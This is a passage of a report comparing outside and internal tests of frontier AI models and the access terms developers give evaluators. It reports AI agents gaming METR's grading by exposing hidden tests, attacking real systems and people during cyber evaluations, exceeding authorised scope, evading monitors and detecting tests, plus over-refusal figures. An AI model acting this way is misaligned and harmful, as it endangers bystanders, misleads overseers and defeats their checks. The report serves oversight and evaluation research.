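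### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's strictest known response to testing followed tests it ran itself. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do.

OpenAI's staff found a fault in GPT-6.1 before launch, and the company withheld the model instead of releasing it with extra filters, which is a level 4 response. UK AISI had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but no outside evaluator is known to have played a decisive part in the decision on GPT-6.1.

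OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had recently promoted that model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A successor that did worse because of this fault would have embarrassed OpenAI, especially after agents had ignored such boundaries in July. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies. The internal test gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but the incident and the scrutiny that followed probably made stopping easier.

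Outsiders know less about this test than about most of the others. The press accounts don't give the failure rate or the highest rate OpenAI would have accepted. By 1 December Gray Swan had published scores for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but they cover other behaviour and don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault.

### No documented case from a small developer

No public account describes a small developer that changed, delayed or withheld a model after an outside test. The Belfer Center study includes no such cases because it covers only frontier systems. Small companies rarely publish system cards, so some cases may be unreported.

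The larger companies' experience wouldn't easily apply to small ones. OpenAI did special engineering work so that UK AISI could test its safeguards, and its technical staff met the testers for months. Anthropic supplied documents on its filters and was at times in daily contact with two government institutes. A ten-person company might not have separate filters to test, or an engineer to spare for months of meetings.

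Faults could also be harder to fix for a small company that uses another developer's model. The company can add its own filter, but if the fault came from the original model's training, the company might have to wait for that developer to fix it or find another model.

### What the cases have in common

The last column of this table is a judgement about the response, and it assumes that the developers' accounts are accurate.

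| Case | Response | Level | Who reports it | Did an outside test cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Fixed two flaws within one business day | 2 | OpenAI, with general support from NIST | Very probably |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | Repaired products and retrained filters | 2 | OpenAI, including UK AISI's view | Probably, for some repairs |
| Anthropic's filters, year to September 2025 | Patched weaknesses and redesigned safeguards | 2 | Anthropic, with general support from NIST | Probably |
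| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Retrained before release, with no retest by Apollo | 3 | Anthropic | Doubtful: staff had seen the same behaviour |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Updated safeguards, then released before UK AISI could check them | 2 | OpenAI and UK AISI | Probably |
| Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 | Paused training and tightened controls | 4 for the incident, 1 for the outside report | OpenAI | Not for the earliest changes; unclear for later ones |
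| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved the planned release | 4 | Press reports | No known decisive role |

When an outside test probably prompted the developer to act, the developer repaired its safeguards and went ahead with the release. Retraining, pauses and a cancelled launch followed internal findings or an actual attack. This fits the earlier calculation, in which easy repairs are worthwhile far more often than delays.

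Timing could produce the same pattern. A company's staff can test a model throughout its training, when there is still time to change it. Outside evaluators often get it a week or two before launch, when customers already expect it and retraining would be far more disruptive. Apollo tested an earlier version of Opus 4, and this is the only one of the pre-release tests after which the developer retrained the model itself.

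The sample is heavily skewed towards repairs that companies wanted to publicise. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the examples in their September 2025 posts, and a developer that ignores a finding has no reason to write about it. This helps explain why the table has no level 0 case. The less flattering details of GPT-5.5 became public partly because UK AISI reported that it couldn't complete its check.

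No outside test in the table clearly led to a delay, and the bias makes that absence more significant. A company that postponed a launch on an independent evaluator's advice could present itself as unusually responsible, so such cases should be more likely than most to become public. But the company might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or revealing that its own staff had missed something serious.

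## Outside and internal tests of the same models compared

It is hard to tell whether an outside test led to a fix without knowing what the developer's own staff had found in the same model. Developers rarely publish those findings, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the company's own results alongside those of several outside evaluators. OpenAI and the evaluators usually agree that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they disagree about whether it can break into the best-protected software and whether it stays within the limits of a task.

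### What has to match

Two testers can get different scores for one model without either making a mistake. One may have tested an earlier version, or a version without safeguards. They may have used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. They may also have used different harnesses, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Testers may also differ in how much computing they pay for, how many attempts they allow and how they score the answers.

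The way refusals are scored can change a result by several percentage points. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions written for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra scored 55.78% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 63.11% when it counted them as right to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, apparently using the same questions, left refusals out and reported 57.8%.

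OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out, as SecureBio did, would give OpenAI a score of

55.78 ÷ (1 − 0.0733) ≈ 60.2%.

SecureBio's published score is two points above OpenAI's, but under the same scoring rule it is about two points below. That difference amounts to seven or eight questions, and a model's score can easily vary that much between two runs. The two results therefore agree closely, though this mainly confirms that both organizations ran the test properly. If the questions are a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory, both scores are misleading in the same way.

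### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The organisation behind the benchmark ran both tests itself. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations (compaction).

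| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness. Changing the harness added 61.5 points even with no reasoning effort, and more than halved the cost. An evaluator who responded to a low score only by spending more on computing could therefore have missed most of what Astra could do.

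OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model could finish much longer commercial games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they looked at Sol's attempts and found that the harness threw away its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

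OpenAI had the advantage of knowing how it had trained the model to use its memory, but it also had an interest in a higher score. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize published Astra's scores under both conditions and said it would keep reporting both. It sees the Standard harness as a way to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter as a way to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

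OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used only the higher score. It said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and its results table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The gap in the table is 92.1 points. With the standard harness for both models, it is 54.9 points, which is still a very large improvement, and the other 37.2 points come from the change of harness.

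The mismatched comparison spread widely. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the two figures without the caveat. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. An outside evaluator can publish a careful result and still have little control over which parts people quote.

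### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a single evaluator can get very different figures from one set of runs on one model. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

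Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions to expose the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
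|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator excludes those attempts. Its time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

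The best rule depends on the purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions has more reason to count some of it as success, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a testing system takes skill. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring its staff's use of the model. This information made METR's judgement less independent of OpenAI than its measurements were, but probably better informed.

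### Whether Astra stays within its task

OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In one test behind this claim, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the "flag" in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

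OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and says it did not train Astra on copies of the test. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with each model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

UK AISI got a different result when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which Astra had already failed several times and internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real target depends on. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody outside the test was at risk. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, Astra attacked outside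 targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

The system card reported these findings on the day of the launch. On 28 September UK AISI added that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did, which directly challenges OpenAI's main message.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI's test put a tempting target next to the task, while UK AISI's left it unclear whether the model was allowed to use the wider internet. A model could learn to leave such a target alone and still go too far when its instructions are vague. OpenAI warned that its result of zero came from two planted services in unusually hard exercises, and that it doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary. But a customer who read only that Astra was better at staying within its scope would not know in which conditions it was worse.

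UK AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. UK AISI was still studying this when the system card came out. It noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack a real one.

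Clean internal scores are also hard to interpret. In June METR said it was reassuring that OpenAI was catching Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour, but that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra, the next flagship model, did misbehave less in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's had, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI has seen no sign that evasion explains Astra's good scores, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

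### Other pairs from the same system card

| Subject | OpenAI's own result | Outside result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol | SecureBio: refused 82.9% of the requests it thought Astra should refuse, up from 66.2% | Both found an improvement, at very different levels |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% | Gray Swan: 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% | Both found an improvement |
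| Deception | Misleading reports on coding tasks about a quarter as common as Sol's | Apollo Research: false data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol | Both found an improvement, but Apollo gives its result little weight |
| Breaking into hardened software | Astra succeeded against a browser and an operating system | Irregular: no success against fully hardened targets | Conflict |

The gap between the two biology results is smaller than it looks, because the tests measured different things. SecureBio chose its own requests and measured how often Astra refused them, while OpenAI measured how often the response was safe, and a careful partial answer can be safe without being a refusal. But SecureBio tested a version with added safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone, so one might have expected SecureBio's figure to be higher. In both tests, Astra also answered a smaller share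 of harmless requests than Sol did, by about one percentage point in OpenAI's test and nearly four in SecureBio's.

In the hacking tests, OpenAI found greater danger than Irregular, an outside security company, did. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's results alone would have made Astra look unable to defeat the best defences, which shows the risk of relying on a single outside test. The difference doesn't prove that Irregular's elicitation was weaker, because the targets may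 not have been equally difficult.

Four private companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards against misuse and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its filters applied, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Apollo had only three days to test Astra. The model's output included suspicion of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. For both reasons, Apollo didn't consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's replays of real staff tasks, the rate of suspicion was 9.6%. The two tests measured suspicion in different settings, but real work is probably harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario, and outside testers rarely have real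 work to use.

### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 did well. It also found that almost all models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

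The refusal result shows what a second set of tests can add. A developer that mainly counts wrong answers will rate a model highly if it refuses whenever it is unsure, and may overlook how unhelpful the model is, which a developer with different priorities will notice at once. The exchange also had specialists test each other's models, and few independent evaluators could match their expertise and computing budgets.

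But the testers were commercial rivals, and each knew its own models much better than the other's. OpenAI warned that this made exact comparisons unfair. In the later dispute over ARC-AGI-3, two unfamiliar settings were enough to triple a score, which suggests the effect could be large. The exchange also covered models already on sale, so neither company could use the results to decide whether to release them.

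### What each side is better placed to find

A developer's staff can compare each version of a model with the last. They also know what was in the training data, so they can tell when a good score comes from memory. Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI noticed that in one task the model had failed to exploit the intended flaw and had then recalled a different, already known one. The company thought the score might be inflated, so it built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 39%.

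Developers can also afford far more testing than outside testers can. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the cost of the models that carried out the attacks.

These advantages don't prevent mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the tests. It also retired a biology test, partly because the name of a setting revealed how many answers were correct and some early versions of the model had detected this.

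Outside tests have the advantage of held-out questions. Developers can write new questions too, as OpenAI did, but then the same company controls both the test and the training. Outsiders may also know more about a narrow subject. OpenAI, for example, uses SecureBio's virology questions in its own tests. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare their models on equal terms.

Outside testers have less stake in the result than developers do, which helps most when they choose what to test. OpenAI had good reason to check that Astra wouldn't repeat the Hugging Face attack, and it reported a perfect score on a test modelled on that attack. UK AISI, which had no launch to protect, looked for a different situation in which the model might still go wrong. But private evaluators still have some stake because they want more work from developers, and contracts can limit what they see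 and say.

METR says an ordinary outside test before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading its developer's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

The overlap between what staff and outside testers find would help to show what an outside test adds. Suppose staff find 20 faults in a model and outsiders find 10, of which 6 are the same. The outsiders have added 4, bringing the total found to 24. If the two groups searched independently, the staff caught about 60% of all the faults (6 of the outsiders' 10), so there are probably about 33 in total (20 ÷ 0.6), and about 9 remain unfound. The true number is likely to be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy faults. Developers could publish these counts without describing the faults.

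### When the test itself does harm

Testing a model's ability to hack usually means switching off some of its safeguards and giving it something to attack. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI was running two such exercises on simulated networks. It gave the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. UK AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks.

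Willison quotes UK AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 cases across 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. Two of the cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved Anthropic's models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

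UK AISI argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in controlled evaluations. The finding was valuable, but the evaluation was not fully controlled, and the people the agents approached had never agreed to take part. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that UK AISI accepted that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

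It was one of several such disclosures that summer. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, and it disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*, a private cybersecurity tester also found that models had exploited parts of the open internet. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so keeping the work in-house does not guarantee safety. But outside testing adds networks that someone has to secure and people who handle models without their usual protections.

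The incidents also reduced outside testing, at least for a time. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. That was a reasonable way to prevent another breach, but it removed an independent check on the ability that had caused the incidents. A service that tests many developers' models would face the same problem on a larger scale, because one badly configured exercise could lead several developers to withdraw at once.

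UK AISI responded by tightening its rules on internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent mid-action. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute is also reviewing the design of its tests so that containment no longer depends on how a model behaves. On 1 October, the institute published an update on these changes and the work still to do.

UK AISI's later test of Astra used a fully simulated internet, which removes most of the danger to bystanders. However, the result is uncertain because Astra could sometimes tell that the internet was simulated. Evaluators may have to accept either some risk to bystanders or some doubt about what their results mean. For models that can write new attacks on real software, accepting the doubt is much better.

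### A developer with almost no internal tests

The ten-person company that retrained an open model for chemists has few of OpenAI's advantages. It can't spend $400,000 looking for jailbreaks, and it has no monitoring system or large record of staff use. But it knows what it trained the model on, so if the training examples included thousands of answered chemistry questions and no refusals, it can tell the evaluator where to look first.

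It also has the original model for comparison. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret requests that a chemistry model should refuse. The original refuses 180 (90%) and the retrained version refuses 130 (65%), a drop of 25 percentage points with a margin of error of about eight points. With the same requests, settings and scoring for both versions, retraining is the only likely explanation for the drop. This test needs no live internet access or hacking, so it carries little risk to outsiders.

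The evaluator's held-out questions and specialist knowledge help this company more than they help OpenAI, because the company's staff have nothing similar. The evaluator is also less likely to soften its findings to please such a small customer. But the evaluator will get less help from the company. METR could use OpenAI's other scores and incident reports when its own measurement of Sol failed, and a small company would have nothing comparable to offer. The company may not even know which settings make the model perform best, since another developer trained the original.

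Repairs would be much easier to attribute to an outside test at the ten-person company. In the earlier example, the outside test accounted for only three of the ten repairs. If the company's own staff would have caught only one of the ten flaws in time, the same test would account for nine repairs.

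## Who sets the terms: access, payment and publication

Unlike the ten-person company, OpenAI and Anthropic can strongly influence their evaluators, because an evaluator needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model and often to publish what it learns. In autumn 2026 both companies promised outsiders better terms, and the agreements that followed show how much control they were willing to give up.

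### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its staff and systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day, including "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

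In private, the companies asked for more control than that. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. They feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. The companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations and not just individual evaluators, it would be much harder for evaluators to compare developers.

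Anthropic replied that this account wasn't true of all its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Their fear of leaks was reasonable. METR's *Updates* discloses that METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a few of its own staff can see the most sensitive.

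### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies and evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model as it works. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's statements, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and on reporting by ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), NPR and Mother Jones.

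| Assessor | Task and duration | Access | What it can publish | What OpenAI can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
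| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Its findings | Confidential information |
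| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's remark.

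That rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks that turn out to be wrong. The limits on who may talk to the assessors are harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. That would probably deter an employee with a complaint about a manager.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider who could read those messages might have noticed the internal warning that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. A fixed list of documents and contacts probably wouldn't have revealed that warning.

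Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of that attack, said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance. But he knows better than most critics what outside investigators need. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

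OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. It calls the agreements a first phase and expects to deepen these relationships. The agreements go much further than OpenAI's earlier external testing, which it describes as open-ended work on early versions of a model, with outside teams using their own methods. The new assessors also get source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. Apollo had three days to test Astra before its release and now has four months.

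These terms still fall short of what Altman promised, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's approval before talking to a colleague. But testers can find serious faults even with narrow access. In an exercise that METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Narrow access limits testers least when they know what they're looking for, as these two did.

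### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though the details were not yet settled. On 15 October it went further, announcing employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

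Anthropic's staff can share information outside certain categories with METR as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR alone is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval and see more than those in the lowest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will consider promoting SecureBio after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to keep its first report agreeable to Anthropic.

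Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle just to read what a leading AI company produces. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

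### What readers see after the redactions

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another problem, that an evaluator may see everything it needs and still be unable to show readers why they should believe its conclusions.

This happened with METR's review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which ran from August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conceded the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than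 is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the review was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it.

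McCandlish has a point, because publishing methods for faster development could increase the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a given passage. A second evaluator could read the full evidence under the same restrictions and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Readers would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, and the methods would stay private.

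Redaction rights haven't kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later found that the company's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

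Even an evaluator that takes no money can depend on being invited back, which gives developers a subtler influence that is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood Research adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions in drafting and redacting the report.

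METR's earlier terms gave it less power to challenge what developers withheld. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers received private reports and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under its October agreement with Anthropic, METR can publicly dispute a redaction, so Anthropic risks some embarrassment if it removes too much.

### The evaluators' own minimum

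Six days after the pledges, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five minimum conditions that evaluators should insist on. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared, and the number later passed 200.

| Condition | OpenAI's November agreements | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators aren't owned by developers, do no other major business with them, and take no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no payment; Goodfire's independence is less clear | METR takes no payment |
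| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four | Only METR has full access; SecureBio and Faculty have less |
| Open methods and findings, with brief and limited redactions | Publication after redaction, which Apollo can describe | Redactions in set categories, which METR can dispute |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has donors, but access depends on OpenAI | METR has donors, but access depends on Anthropic |
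| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Not met | Largely met, apart from model architecture |

Goodfire is the hardest to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is some evidence that it values its independence. Goodfire's agreement has the most direct link to repairs, since OpenAI expects its own researchers to use the findings to make models safer, but being useful to OpenAI's researchers doesn't by itself make Goodfire a reliable source for the public.

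The letter's conditions would make findings more trustworthy, but none of them obliges a developer to respond to a finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a public response with deadlines. Adding this as a sixth condition would help testing change developers' behaviour at least as much as broader access would.

Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity, and Transluce later accepted access limited to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved. That was probably better than no access. But each evaluator that accepts such limits makes it easier for a developer to turn away one that asks for more. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they all refused to work without the same minimum level of access.

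### Scale AI's conflicts of interest

Scale AI would have trouble meeting the letter's first condition because it sells training data to developers and Meta owns a 49% non-voting stake in it. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work after Meta invested. These ties could bias Scale's results.

Scale AI may sell more data when models score poorly on its benchmarks. If a Scale benchmark shows that models are weak at chemistry, for example, developers may want more chemistry data, which Scale can sell them. The company's May 2026 essay on the need for independent evaluators ended with an advertisement that offered to solve readers' "data bottleneck".

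Customers who buy its training data could also have an advantage in its tests. If similar experts write both the training examples and the test questions, a customer's model may score higher because it was trained on similar material. Keeping the questions private stops models from memorising them but doesn't remove this advantage.

Finally, Meta could benefit from knowing a competitor's weaknesses a few weeks before launch, even without seeing the model. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that Scale has favoured anyone or leaked anything.

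Under Scale AI's proposed framework, government agencies would choose which risks to test. That helps with the choice of subject but does much less to prevent models from being tested on familiar questions or to protect confidential models. Scale promises impartial evaluation in its essay but doesn't mention Meta's stake or describe any barrier between its testing staff and its data business.

Comparing Scale's results with another evaluator's could show whether Scale's customers do unusually well on its tests. Suppose its customers average 60% on a Scale test and 55% on a similar test from someone else, while other developers average 50% and 52%. The customers score five points higher on Scale's test and the other developers score two points lower, which gives the customers a relative advantage of seven points. The data they bought from Scale could be an innocent explanation, but anyone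 choosing between models would want to know about the advantage. Scale would have to give an auditor its customer list for this check.

### The same conditions for a ten-person developer

An open service can test a model through an interface, which lets the developer keep the model on its own computers. But the developer can then log the test questions, which is the risk Scale's leaderboard rule is meant to address. The evaluator also can't be sure which model is answering.

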